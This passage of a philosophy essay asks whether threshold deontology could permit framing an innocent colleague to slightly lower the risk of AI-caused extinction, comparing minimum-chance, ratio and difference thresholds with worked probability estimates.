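| 10,000 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 8.2 million | 1.0% |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 1.0% |

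For large disasters, this model works much like requiring a minimum chance of success. Both forbid the employee to frame the colleague for a 0.9% chance of saving everyone, which is hard to accept. Unlike that requirement, the model also forbids framing the colleague for a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, because the expected number of lives saved is only 10.

The argument so far gives no reason to set the ceiling at 100,000 rather than some other number. The forgery would be permissible at a δ of one in 100 million only if the ceiling were at least 100 billion. A threshold deontologist who accepts this formula therefore has to decide whether preventing extinction could be worth 100 billion times as much as saving one life.

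## Why some deontologists refuse to multiply by probability

Tenenbaum (2017) argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that multiplying values by probabilities belongs to consequentialism and that traditional deontologists have no reason to adopt it. Investors calculate expected returns because they want as much money as possible, but deontologists do not aim to maximize rule-keeping, since they would refuse to frame one person to prevent five framings. If framing is wrong because it shows contempt for the victim, it is hard to say what multiplying that wrong by a probability of 8% would mean.

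### Acts instead of gambles

Tenenbaum's alternative starts from what a person is able to choose:

1. Constraints govern intentional acts, such as framing someone. They do not rank states of the world by how many people have been framed.
2. In most cases, a person can do something intentionally only if they know they can do it.
3. So a person who cannot know that an act will succeed has a different act available from a person who can.
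4. So a risky choice is not a discounted version of a certain one. It is a choice between different acts, which need their own rules.

If a soldier does not know whether they can run at a six-minute-mile pace, a reasonable officer will order them to try, which is different from ordering them to do it. Similarly, someone who buys a lottery ticket can hope to win but cannot win intentionally.

Tenenbaum applies this to a husband who remembers promising his wife something but has forgotten what. Buying yogurt is the most likely possibility, though still not very likely. If he had to maximise expected promise-keeping, he would have to buy the yogurt. Tenenbaum finds this implausible and thinks the husband should find out what he promised. If he can't, he can no longer set out to keep the promise, so he isn't obliged to buy yogurt, though he may owe his wife an apology.

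Because the forgery is sure to work, framing the colleague is an act the employee can choose, and the constraint forbids it. The employee cannot choose to avert extinction in the same way, because at a δ of one in 100 million they can only frame the colleague in the hope of saving humanity. A threshold deontologist makes an exception for someone who saves thousands of people by framing one. On Tenenbaum's approach, the employee would be doing something different from that, rather than a small fraction of it, and could not use the figure of 82 expected lives to determine whether it was allowed.

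### Do the premises hold?

The first premise suits an absolutist better than a threshold deontologist. A threshold deontologist weighs an act against the number of lives at stake, and saving lives comes in degrees. Tenenbaum's objection that there is no quantity to multiply is therefore good when applied to the chance of breaking a constraint (p), but weaker when applied to the chance of averting the catastrophe (δ), which is the only uncertainty in the forgery. A threshold deontologist could agree that nobody can commit 8% of a framing and still think that a one in ten chance of saving everyone counts for far more than a one in 100 million chance.

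The second premise is controversial, as Tenenbaum acknowledges. A basketball player who makes 70% of her free throws surely sinks one intentionally, even though she could not have known it would go in. But hardly anyone would say that a lottery winner won intentionally, and the employee's chances are like a lottery ticket holder's. The premise is fairly safe when δ is one in 100 million, but doubtful when it is 70%.

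The greatest difficulty with refusing to multiply by probability is that probabilities still seem to matter by degrees. Tenenbaum describes a driver taking food to a famine-stricken town who could take a short cut across farmland where children may be playing. The driver may not take it if children are likely to be there, but should take it in harvest season, when a strict rule keeps them out. If the famine gets worse, the reason to take the short cut can't get weaker.

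Tenenbaum accepts all of this, but argues that it shows only whether a higher probability counts for or against an act, not that we should multiply by it. Suppose you may not seriously endanger a bystander to stop an attacker, though you may expose her to a trivial risk. If she is running into your line of fire, aiming a millimetre to one side makes you slightly less likely to hit her, but that hardly makes the shot permissible. Standard expected utility theory implies that in some case a change that small must make an impermissible shot permissible. The theory also has trouble with a rescuer who can reach only one of two bays, each with three people drowning, and has a 98% chance of reaching one in time and a 97% chance of reaching the other. Tenenbaum thinks the rescuer may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, and would think the same if there were twenty people in each bay.

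Tenenbaum proposes separate rules for killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk. These categories have vague edges and do not simply correspond to ranges of probability. Someone with terrible aim who shoots at a man from ten metres away may be less likely to kill him than a mediocre driver who takes him home, yet only the shooter endangers him in the relevant sense. The example shows that something besides probability matters, but not that probability stops mattering once we have put an act in one of these categories.

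To judge the forgery, we would need similar categories for benefits, perhaps "giving humanity a real chance" and "clutching at a straw". A one in ten chance would presumably belong in the first and a one in 100 million chance in the second. This would be much like requiring a minimum chance of success, but without a precise cutoff.

High stakes cause another problem. Suppose a llama's owner knows that it doesn't spit, so he charges a little girl $20 to pet it, even though she hates being spat on. He then hears that she is so allergic to llama saliva that being spat on would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. He should no longer let her near it, although his evidence about the llama hasn't changed. Tenenbaum suggests that when so much is at stake, he no longer *knows* that it won't spit. But the same could be said about the employee, who seems to know that the forgery will make no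 difference until they remember that everyone's life is at stake. If higher stakes can take away knowledge whenever ignoring a risk would be reckless, they affect the verdict much as they do in an expected-value calculation.

Tenenbaum has a better answer to the agglomeration problem. He considers a rule that you may kill an attacker in self-defence only if you know that the attacker is culpable. If you know this about each of two attackers, you may shoot both, and if you know it about neither, you may shoot neither. The rule sets no percentage limit on risk, so the two risks combined cannot exceed one. The rule resembles the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, although Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, argues that a threshold standard of that kind cannot work for killing in general.

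Knowledge doesn't fully remove the problem, because a soldier in a long war may know each time that the target is a combatant and still be unable to say that all of them were. Tenenbaum replies that a series of acts can be wrong even when each act in it is permissible. An office worker may occasionally take a dog in the lift despite a tiny risk that an allergic colleague will get stuck there with it. But a lift attendant who brings the dog every day could not call the eventual accident a tragic coincidence.

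Lazar defends multiplying by probability because a deontologist who dislikes a verdict can change the value assigned to the outcome instead of how probability discounts it. He thinks probabilities should reflect the evidence and values should reflect the moral reasons. Tenenbaum grants that with enough ingenuity someone could find a formula to match almost any set of verdicts, but thinks that the more complicated the formula gets, the less likely it is to explain them. Both points seem right, but they don't settle what the employee should do, because Lazar's method can fit either verdict on the forgery and Tenenbaum's needs a rule for slim hopes that nobody has supplied.

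### Setting the will against a good

Pruss gives another reason to doubt that a 1% chance of breaking a constraint is 1% as bad as breaking it. If you may not break a certain constraint even to save a million lives, then breaking it must count as worse than a million deaths. On this calculation, a 1% chance of breaking it must be worse than 10,000 deaths, so an act that would save 10,000 people would be forbidden even though it is 99% likely to break no constraint. Pruss finds this very implausible, though he understands why a person of principle would refuse to break the constraint knowingly.

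One could object that 10,000 deaths may not be 10,000 times as bad as one. Pruss therefore adds a case in which both the deaths and the violation are uncertain. A bomb has a 99% chance of being defective and a 1% chance of killing a million people. The only way to disarm it has an independent 1% chance of violating a constraint. Multiplying by probability discounts the deaths and the violation equally, so disarming the bomb should be wrong, as it would be if both were certain. Yet it seems plausible that you should disarm it.

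His tentative explanation is that constraints come from a basic good, such as an innocent person's life. Someone whose act will very probably destroy that good sets their will against it, while someone who runs a small risk of destroying it does not. This fits the difference between the employee's two options quite well. Forging the evidence sets the employee's will against an innocent person whatever the value of δ, while reporting strong evidence of bribery with an 8% chance of error probably does not.

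Pruss's explanation is less helpful at intermediate probabilities. A person who is 40% likely to be destroying an innocent life may be setting their will against it, and Pruss does not say how high the probability must be before they are. Threshold deontologists think enough good can justify setting one's will against an innocent person, but the explanation doesn't settle whether a one in 100 million chance of that good is enough.

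### When taking the risk is part of the wrong

On Pruss's suggestion, how wrong an act is depends on how likely it was to do harm. Lazar develops a related idea in more detail in *Risky Killing* (2017). Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the building had been checked and the chance that anyone was there was 1%. In another, she heard a voice that might have been a television, and the chance was 80%. Most philosophers would say that Allie is more blameworthy in the second version but that what she does to Bruce is equally bad in both. Lazar thinks that what she does to him is also worse in the second.

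One of his reasons is disrespect. By going ahead at 80%, Allie values an innocent person's life at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At 1%, we can infer only that she values it at no more than 100 times the profit. By the same calculation, the employee who forges the evidence to save 82 expected lives treats the wrong to the colleague as no worse than 82 deaths. Making the honest report, with its 8% chance of error, is consistent with treating that wrong as equal to 1,025 deaths.

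Lazar's other reason is security. People are secure when others would avoid wronging them in a wide range of circumstances, not just by luck. In the second version, Allie shows that she would have gone ahead at any risk up to 80%, so Bruce's survival depended much more on chance.

This raises a problem for expected utility theory, which gives each outcome a fixed value. If Lazar is right, "Bruce dies in the explosion" has no fixed value, because his death is a worse wrong the more likely it was. If recklessness can wrong people even when nobody gets hurt, the problem extends to harmless outcomes too. On that view, a man who spins the cylinder of a revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty.

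The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raises a similar worry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). He doubts the conventional division of labour, in which moral philosophers judge cases with known outcomes and decision theorists then add the probabilities without further moral input. Throwing a brick down on someone from a high building is an attack, while throwing it down without checking who is below is carelessness, and the two acts differ in more than the probability of hitting someone. Professional risk analysts often lose this distinction because, as Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, they use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its disvalue.

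We can repair the formula by describing outcomes more finely, so that "Bruce dies after Allie ran a 1% risk" and "Bruce dies after Allie ran an 80% risk" have different values. Lazar favours this approach. Suppose the wrong of getting an innocent person convicted is equivalent to 500 deaths plus another 500 × p for the disrespect involved in running the risk. (These numbers are made up, and chosen so that a certain violation still equals 1,000 deaths.) The honest report then counts as

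0.08 × (500 + 500 × 0.08) = 43 deaths,

compared with 80 if the wrong did not depend on the risk. With 82 lives to save in expectation, the employee could make the report even if the chance of innocence were as high as 14%. The forgery still needs to save 1,000. *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty* (2023) also concludes that we should not expect the seriousness of a wrong to rise in a straight line with the risk.

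The best-known arguments for maximising expected utility are proofs that anyone with consistent preferences among gambles acts as if they were maximising it. The standard proofs assume that any outcome can occur with any probability, and Lazar's repair conflicts with this assumption. "Bruce dies after Allie ran an 80% risk" cannot be the result of a gamble in which he had a 1% chance of dying, so some of the gambles that the proofs require make no sense. This isn't a problem for Lazar, because he does not rely on those proofs. A deontologist who adopts his repair can still maximise expected utility, but can't claim that rationality itself demands it.

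### Permitted without being required

Many deontologists also deny that people must always choose the best option. In one example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many deontologists think the bystander may divert it but doesn't have to, even though diverting it would be better. Philosophers say that the bystander has a *lesser-evil option*.

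Lazar gives three judgements that many people share but that are hard to fit on a single scale of better and worse. You may divert a trolley from ten people towards two. If you can stop only one of two trolleys, you may save your son instead of ten strangers. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley towards two people. If saving your son mattered more than saving ten, and saving ten mattered more than not killing two, then saving your son should matter more than not killing two, which conflicts with the third judgement. Lazar concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength. A reason can be strong enough to *justify* an act without being strong enough to *require* it.

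Lazar first proposed a decision rule that makes room for self-interest. An act is permissible if no other act is better in expectation, or if every better act either requires too great a sacrifice from the agent or is better only because it benefits the agent. This explains why you need not give a stranger your theatre ticket, but not why a bystander may decline to divert a trolley, since pulling the lever requires almost no sacrifice. Lazar took up this problem with the philosopher Peter Graham.

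They consider two ways of explaining the option away. Perhaps killing someone is a heavy personal cost, even when it is justified. But we can suppose that the bystander will see nothing and that the memory will vanish at once, and diverting the trolley still seems optional. Or perhaps killing one and letting five die are roughly equal, so that neither is really better. Uncertainty makes trouble for this explanation. Suppose that twenty people are in danger and there are two levers:

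- One lever kills one person and saves all twenty.
- The other kills two people and saves only five of the twenty.

You can't tell which lever is which. If pulling the good lever is only roughly equal to doing nothing, and pulling the bad one is clearly worse, then a gamble between them is worse than doing nothing unless you are very unlikely to pull the bad one, so you would have to let all twenty die. If only five people were in danger, the bad lever would save everyone the good one did, and the gamble would look less bad. Having more lives to save would therefore make pulling a lever harder to justify, when it should make it easier.

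Lazar and Graham's solution is to add a clause to the rule, so that an act is also permissible if every better act would impose unreasonable expected burdens on other people. Diverting the trolley can then be the better act but still optional, because it would kill the person on the side track. They argue that requiring someone to sacrifice an innocent person endorses the sacrifice more strongly than allowing it does, and so needs a stronger justification. Much depends on what counts as "unreasonable", and the rule sets no numerical threshold. But it lets the bystander weigh all the lives at stake, including those that pulling each lever might end, before deciding whether to pull one.

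Not everyone accepts lesser-evil options. The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that an agent who is justified in killing one person to save others is nearly always required to do so. This view is uncomfortable to combine with a harm threshold that counts expected lives, because an employee who refused to frame an innocent colleague at a δ of one in 8 million, just past the threshold, would be doing wrong.

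With lesser-evil options, an act can be permissible without being a duty, because the threshold for obligation can be higher than the threshold for permission. Suppose that framing someone becomes permissible at 1,000 expected lives and obligatory at 10,000. The employee then may forge the evidence, but need not, if δ is between about one in 8.2 million and one in 820,000. If the forgery were certain to save all 8.2 billion people, it would probably be a duty, and Lazar and Graham's view allows for that.

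The difference also matters to the colleague. Lazar and Graham suggest that someone who chooses to impose a cost when they could permissibly have avoided it may owe the victim more compensation, and that other people may more readily step in to prevent it. If the forgery is permissible but not required, a co-worker who discovers it could have a good case for exposing it.

### Necessity and a reasonable chance of success

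The ethics of self-defence and war contains older rules for harming people when the benefit is uncertain. Defensive harm has to be *necessary*, so a person may not shoot an attacker if they could escape just as safely by closing a door. When the alternatives have different chances of working, the more harmful one counts as necessary only if it improves the odds by enough to justify the extra harm.

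We have assumed that the employee has no honest way to get the same delay, but they may have an honest way to get part of it. Suppose a warning to regulators would lower the odds of extinction by one in 200 million, saving 41 lives in expectation. If the employee must choose between the warning and the forgery, the forgery would save only another 41 lives in expectation, and that extra benefit has to justify framing the colleague. Comparing the forgery only with doing nothing would overstate its benefit.

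In the just war tradition, a state also should not go to war without a *reasonable chance of success*. Many writers apply a similar condition to individual self-defence. The simplest argument for it is that people harmed in a hopeless cause suffer for nothing. Leaders may also sacrifice the lives of soldiers and civilians who had little say in the decision, and people who are frightened or angry tend to overrate their chances. Requiring leaders to show a real prospect of success, however good their cause, guards against this.

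The main objection is that the condition seems to forbid heroic resistance. The fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943 had practically no hope of defeating the German forces or of surviving, and hardly anyone thinks they wronged the soldiers they killed. The condition also appears to favour strong aggressors, since weaker victims have less right to fight back. Some philosophers answer that the ghetto fighters were also defending their honour and dignity, and that they succeeded in defending these. Others say the condition does not protect attackers who have made themselves liable to harm.

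Another objection is that the success condition is redundant. The harm a defender does must already be proportionate to the good they can expect to achieve, and a poor chance of success lowers that expected good. This seems right for ordinary stakes. But when the stakes are enormous, the expected good can be large even if the chance of success is tiny, so the success condition would forbid acts that proportionality allows.

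No agreed number defines a reasonable chance, but one in 100 million is not reasonable in any ordinary sense. Delaying the model matters only if it prevents a catastrophe, so the certainty of a delay doesn't give the forgery an excellent chance of success. The ghetto fighters could count defending their dignity as a success because dignity was worth defending for its own sake. The colleague is also innocent, so the employee can't argue that the victim is liable to harm. If a success condition applies to anyone, it should apply to people who harm the innocent.

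The ordinary soldier is the hardest case for applying the condition to δ. One soldier's shot may improve the odds of winning a war by less than one in a million, yet nobody thinks that each shot needs a reasonable chance of deciding the war. The condition applies to the campaign, and the soldier's shot is justified as part of it. An employee acting alone can't justify their act this way. If they belonged to an organised effort with a good chance of preventing extinction, they could, but they would still have to explain why that effort needed an innocent person in prison.

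## How much one person's act can change the odds of extinction

An employee can be right that extinction is likely and still be able to do almost nothing about it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). That figure is the chance that the catastrophe happens, while δ is the amount by which the employee lowers that chance by forging the evidence. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, δ may be only one in 100 million, which is ten million times smaller.

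Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses a story to distinguish the probability of catastrophe from the probability that one person can prevent it. (A Pascal's mugging is a demand backed by a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.) God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley promises to fix the coin in return for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell gives you no reason to hand over the wallet unless the stranger is likely enough to be able to fix the coin. A high risk of catastrophe does leave more room for improvement, since nobody can lower a 10% risk by more than 10 percentage points, but we can't infer from it how much one person can lower the risk.

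### Building δ step by step

We can build δ from three probabilities:

δ = (chance that the act has its intended effect) × (chance that this effect prevents extinction) − (chance that the act causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened)

For the forgery the first is 1, because the employee knows that it will delay the model. The second is small because several things have to be true at once. Here is one way to reach one in 100 million, with invented numbers:

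- The chance that AI causes extinction if the employee does nothing is 10%.
- If it does, there is a 1 in 10 chance that this company's model is the cause, and not a rival's.
- If so, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company fails to make up the lost time by replacing the colleague.
- If it fails, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses the extra time to find and fix the fault that would have killed everyone.

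Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in 100 million. Doubling the risk of extinction to 20% would only double δ, to 164 expected lives. But if the last two estimates should each be ten times higher, the forgery would save 8,200 lives in expectation, well above the threshold of 1,000. The employee probably has a firmer opinion about the first number than about the last two.

### When the act backfires

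The forgery could also make extinction more likely, although we have so far assumed that a delay can only help. A journalist might uncover the forgery, and the public might then stop believing honest warnings about the model. The company might replace the colleague with someone less careful, or a more reckless rival might take the lead. We have to include these risks in δ.

| Chance of preventing extinction | Chance of causing it | δ | Expected lives saved |
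|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0 | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 200 million | 41 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 million | minus 1 in 100 million | −82 |
| 1 in 8 million | 1 in 320 million | 1 in 8.2 million | 999 |

In the third row, a one in 50 million chance of backfiring turns a forgery that would save 82 people in expectation into one that would kill 82. That chance is larger than the chance of success, though in ordinary life we would call it negligible. In the last row, the forgery would just pass the threshold if it could not backfire, but a chance of backfiring one fortieth the size of the chance of success is enough to keep it below.

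The same problem affects people who break no rules. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a model for comparing charitable projects, in which work against existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) can accidentally cause the disaster it aims to prevent. When the model included the distant future, the estimated average effect switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 simulated outcomes. It stabilised only after billions of simulations. An employee who acts once, on a rough guess, is in a much worse position to know the sign of δ.

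Even the assumption that delay is good in itself needs support. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that researchers have put far more effort into predicting when advanced AI will arrive than into working out which arrival date would be safest. A delay gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also leaves them exposed for longer to lethal threats that a safe AI could prevent, such as an engineered pandemic.

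### Estimates of what one person achieves

The available estimates of δ are for whole careers in honest research. In the low case in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026), there is a 1% chance that safety research lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Divided among 10,000 researchers, that is an expected reduction of one in 100 million each. In the median case, there is a 50% chance of a five-point reduction, divided among 2,500 researchers. That is one in 100,000 each, or 1,000 times the low estimate.

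*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by an undergraduate choosing a career, works through the steps separately. The student assumed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, a 5% relative reduction in that risk each time the total amount of safety research doubles, and a 30% discount factor because someone else might have done the same work. A short career would add about 1.7 researcher-years to a total of 15,000, which is 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying these together gives

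0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.00016 × 0.3 ≈ 1 in 55 million.

The student attributed the 0.75% to forecasters who had actually said 25%. This correction alone makes δ about 33 times larger. A forgery would then save about 5,000 people in expectation instead of about 150, which would make it permitted rather than forbidden. The student now warns that other inputs may also be wrong, and had already admitted that nobody has measured the 5%.

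Dividing a field's achievement by its headcount also overstates what one more person adds. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. If each doubling of the field lowers the risk by one percentage point, growing from one researcher to 1,000 takes about ten doublings and lowers the risk by about ten points. That averages about one in 10,000 per researcher, but one more researcher would lower the risk by only about one in 70,000.

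In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that you should judge an act by the difference it makes, rather than by your share of what a group achieves. In his example, four people are about to stand on a platform, where their combined weight will raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you joined, your share of the rescue would be twenty lives, but you would add nothing to it, because the four could save the miners without you, and the ten others would die. An employee who learns that regulators are about to stop the model anyway therefore cannot justify the forgery by claiming part of the credit for stopping it.

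According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen holds that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. At that rate, $1 million buys a δ of one in 100 million. We stipulated that the employee has no honest way to get the same *delay*, but a well-paid employee who could give or raise $1 million over a career would have an honest way to get the same reduction in risk. The forgery would then fail the test of necessity, whatever the threshold is.

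### Parfit on small chances

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit argues that it is a mistake to treat a one-in-100-million chance as no chance at all when the stakes are high enough or when people take the chance often enough.

The main example happens to use the same number. Someone voting in a large, closely divided state might have a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to the average American, the expected value of the vote is

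$100 × 200,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = $200,

so an unselfish person has good reason to spend an hour voting. The size of the population roughly cancels out the smallness of the chance.

Parfit also imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each component of a reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, we should expect a catastrophe about every ten days. Real safety engineers do not ignore such chances. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of airline pilots, whom most people admire for continuing to practise for engine failures even though fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of one.

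Some philosophers doubt the figures for voting. Jason Brennan argues that a typical vote has an expected benefit worth far less than a millionth of a penny. Barnett replies in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) that voting is rational if the average benefit of electing the better candidate is at least twice the cost of voting, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Barnett thinks the second condition is roughly met in any fairly close race. The weaker candidate's probability of winning must be 10% or more, and the probability of a narrow result, with the loser on 45% to 50% of the vote, must be 5% or more.

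The two sides can differ so widely because the chance of a tie depends on what the voter is unsure about. If we know that each of 100 million voters has an independent 50.5% chance of supporting the favourite, the probability of a tie has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. If we think instead that the favourite's share could be anything from 45% to 55%, with every total about equally likely, there are 10 million possible totals and the chance of a tie is about one in 10 million. Past elections help us choose between these models, but the employee has no past extinctions to go on and has to guess how close humanity is to the line between survival and disaster.

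Another objection is that it is appropriate to ignore many small risks, as Hiller argues in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*. Someone who goes for a walk may trip, and someone who stays at home slightly raises their risk of heart disease, so a person who investigated every such chance would never get anything done. Barrington notes that other writers have used the same idea to defend free-riding, arguing that one person's contribution to a large cause has a negligible chance of making the difference. Ignoring small risks seems a sensible way to save time, particularly when they lie on both sides and roughly cancel. The case for ignoring them is much less convincing once somebody has identified a particular chance of affecting billions of people. Even that chance might be too small to matter, but this depends on how to treat tiny probabilities in general.

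Our intuitions on this point are also suspect. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* reports nine experiments suggesting that people undervalue an action when it is much smaller than the problem it affects. The researchers found this bias among elected policymakers, lawyers and judges as well as the general public. It may be part of the reason a δ of one in 100 million feels like nothing.

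### From voting to framing

Parfit's argument shows that the employee should not round δ down to zero, but it does not show that 82 expected lives can justify framing someone. Suppose a voter knows that a neighbour will vote for the worse candidate, and could have the neighbour arrested on a false charge on the morning of the election. The arrest would change the margin by one vote, as casting a vote does, so it would have about the same expected benefit. Someone can accept Parfit's reason for voting without being committed to having the neighbour arrested.

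One difference is that the voter gives up an hour of their own time, which they are free to do for a slim chance of helping others, while the neighbour has not agreed to spend a day in a cell. Parfit's principle about benefits is meant for anyone who gives some weight to doing good, including people who also accept other moral rules, and it leaves open what those rules forbid. The example of the nuclear engineer, if anything, supports the colleague's position, because taking tiny chances of *causing* deaths seriously makes the engineer more careful about harming people.

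Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, argues that, on premises drawn from Thomas Aquinas, avoiding human-caused extinction is a strict duty, which people cannot discharge by doing good elsewhere. The same view forbids killing, lying or stealing to reduce the risk, and directs people to research and political work instead. These positions are consistent, because a person can think that every small reduction in risk matters enormously and still think that only some ways of achieving it are permissible.

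Parfit's argument therefore refutes a rule that treats chances below 1% as zero, but not a minimum-chance rule that applies only to breaking constraints. A threshold deontologist who counts expected harm can weigh the chance at its full value, as Parfit does, and will still forbid the forgery, because the expected harm of 82 is below the threshold of 1,000.

### Many people acting at once

Parfit also argues that an act with no noticeable effect can still be right or wrong because of what a set of such acts does together, which causes more trouble for thresholds. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand wounded men in the desert share it equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, but everyone should pour theirs in. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion about such imperceptible effects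 but finds the arguments for it highly questionable. That dispute doesn't affect the employee's case, because extinction would be noticeable and only its probability is small, but the advice to look at sets of acts still applies.

Suppose two million people can each commit a forgery like the employee's, against two million different innocent colleagues, and each forgery has an independent one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. The chance that at least one succeeds is

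1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^2,000,000 ≈ 2%.

With a minimum chance of 1%, the rule forbids each forgery on its own but permits them as a group. This is the agglomeration problem in reverse. Kosonen's *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* relies on a similar mismatch, in which ignoring small chances for each individual gives a different result from ignoring them for the whole population.

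A defender of the minimum has to decide whether it applies to each act's chance of success or to the whole group's. If it applies to each act, two million people acting separately are forbidden to commit their forgeries, but one organiser who could set off all of them with a single instruction is permitted to do so, although the same people would go to prison for the same chance of saving humanity. This is the problem of shooting two skiers with one bullet, with the verdicts reversed. If the minimum applies to the whole group, each forger is permitted to act only because so many strangers are doing the same. Neither option is attractive, and lowering the minimum only reduces the number of forgeries needed to raise the problem. With a minimum of one in a million, about a hundred would be enough.

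A ratio threshold avoids this. Two million forgeries that together have a 2% chance of success save 164 million lives in expectation, or 82 for each innocent person framed, as before. (The true figure is about 81, because a second successful forgery would save no additional lives.) If the threshold is 1,000 expected lives per violation, the group falls just as far short of it as the single employee does.

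A difference threshold fares worst. If we again count a conviction as one life lost, each forgery has an expected difference of 81. Twelve forgeries total 972, which is below the threshold, and thirteen total 1,053, which is above it. The threshold would therefore permit thirteen employees to commit the forgeries together but forbid any one of them to commit a forgery alone.

| Threshold | One forgery | Thirteen | Two million |
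|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum chance of 1% | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Expected difference of 1,000 | forbids | permits | permits |
| Expected ratio of 1,000 to 1 | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Stakes alone | permits | permits | permits |

A minimum-chance rule can forbid a single act but permit many such acts taken together, and adding a ratio requirement does not fix this. At a δ of one in a million, a forgery saves 8,200 lives in expectation and easily meets the ratio, but it fails the 1% minimum. Twenty thousand such forgeries have a combined chance of 2% and pass both tests.

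The ratio rule is consistent here because the forgeries are independent. It needs more care when acts depend on each other. Suppose the model will be delayed only if four managers all go to prison, and the delay would save 1,025 lives in expectation. Four employees each plan to frame one manager. If three are certain to go ahead, the fourth framing would save all 1,025 lives in expectation, which passes the threshold. Each employee can reason this way, but together they frame four people for the same 1,025 lives, or about 256 per person framed, which is far too few. To avoid this, we have to apply the ratio to the whole plan as well as to each person's part in it.

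The arithmetic also leaves out two limits on a real campaign of forgeries. However many people took part, they could not lower a 10% risk by more than ten percentage points. And if the public discovered even a few hundred convictions based on forged evidence, it would stop trusting both the courts and the people warning about AI.

### Passing the choice outward

A Substack post on what moderate deontology requires makes a related argument against threshold deontology itself, using ever larger groups of people.

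Suppose the threshold for killing one person is saving 100 lives. You can kill someone or pass the choice to twelve other people. Each of them can kill someone or pass the choice to twelve more, who will certainly kill one person each. For each of the first twelve, passing leads to twelve deaths, well below the threshold, so each ought to pass. If they all do, 144 people die, so you ought to kill one person now. But if you knew that the first twelve would wrongly kill, passing would lead to only twelve deaths and you ought to pass, so the wrongdoing of others seems to count in favour of passing.

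This is less damaging than it sounds. The reason in favour of passing is that fewer people die, and that sometimes happens because someone behaves badly. If a thief is going to steal a murderer's gun, we have reason to worry less about the murderer, but we don't have to approve of theft.

The example is more useful as another test of difference thresholds. Each of the twelve people can kill one person to save twelve, a difference of eleven, which does not meet a difference threshold of 100. If they act as a group, they can kill twelve to save 144, and the difference of 132 passes the threshold. The ratio is twelve to one in both cases.

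### How much the future adds

These totals count only people now alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, about 10 million billion future lives are at stake, and that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. That reduction is one in 100 million, the same as the employee's δ. If those future lives count, the forgery's expected benefit is 100,000 times the threshold.

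Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such figures are inflated. To gain all those lives, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row, which is very unlikely unless the risk in each century falls to around two in a million. Preventing one catastrophe now does nothing to prevent the next. If the risk of extinction in every later century is r, the expected number of centuries gained by surviving this one is 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …, which equals 1/r. With v lives in each century, an act that lowers this century's risk by δ saves

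δ × v / r

lives in expectation. The result for the forgery, with ten billion lives per century, is:

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries gained | Expected lives saved | With a threshold of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 500 | forbids |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | just permits |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | permits |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | permits |

So the more dangerous the employee thinks the future is, the weaker the case for the forgery. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe humanity faces a high risk century after century have less reason to think that getting through one century is astronomically valuable.

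The size of the future population is uncertain too. Thorstad cites one projection in which birth rates have fallen so far that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. Even if we add thirty billion to those now alive, the forgery saves only 382 lives in expectation.

These corrections can change practical conclusions. One published estimate, on its most favourable assumptions, was that a $250 billion programme against biological threats would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumed a 20% risk of extinction in each century and a programme that would reduce biological risk only in this one, the estimate rose to between $250 and $1,000.

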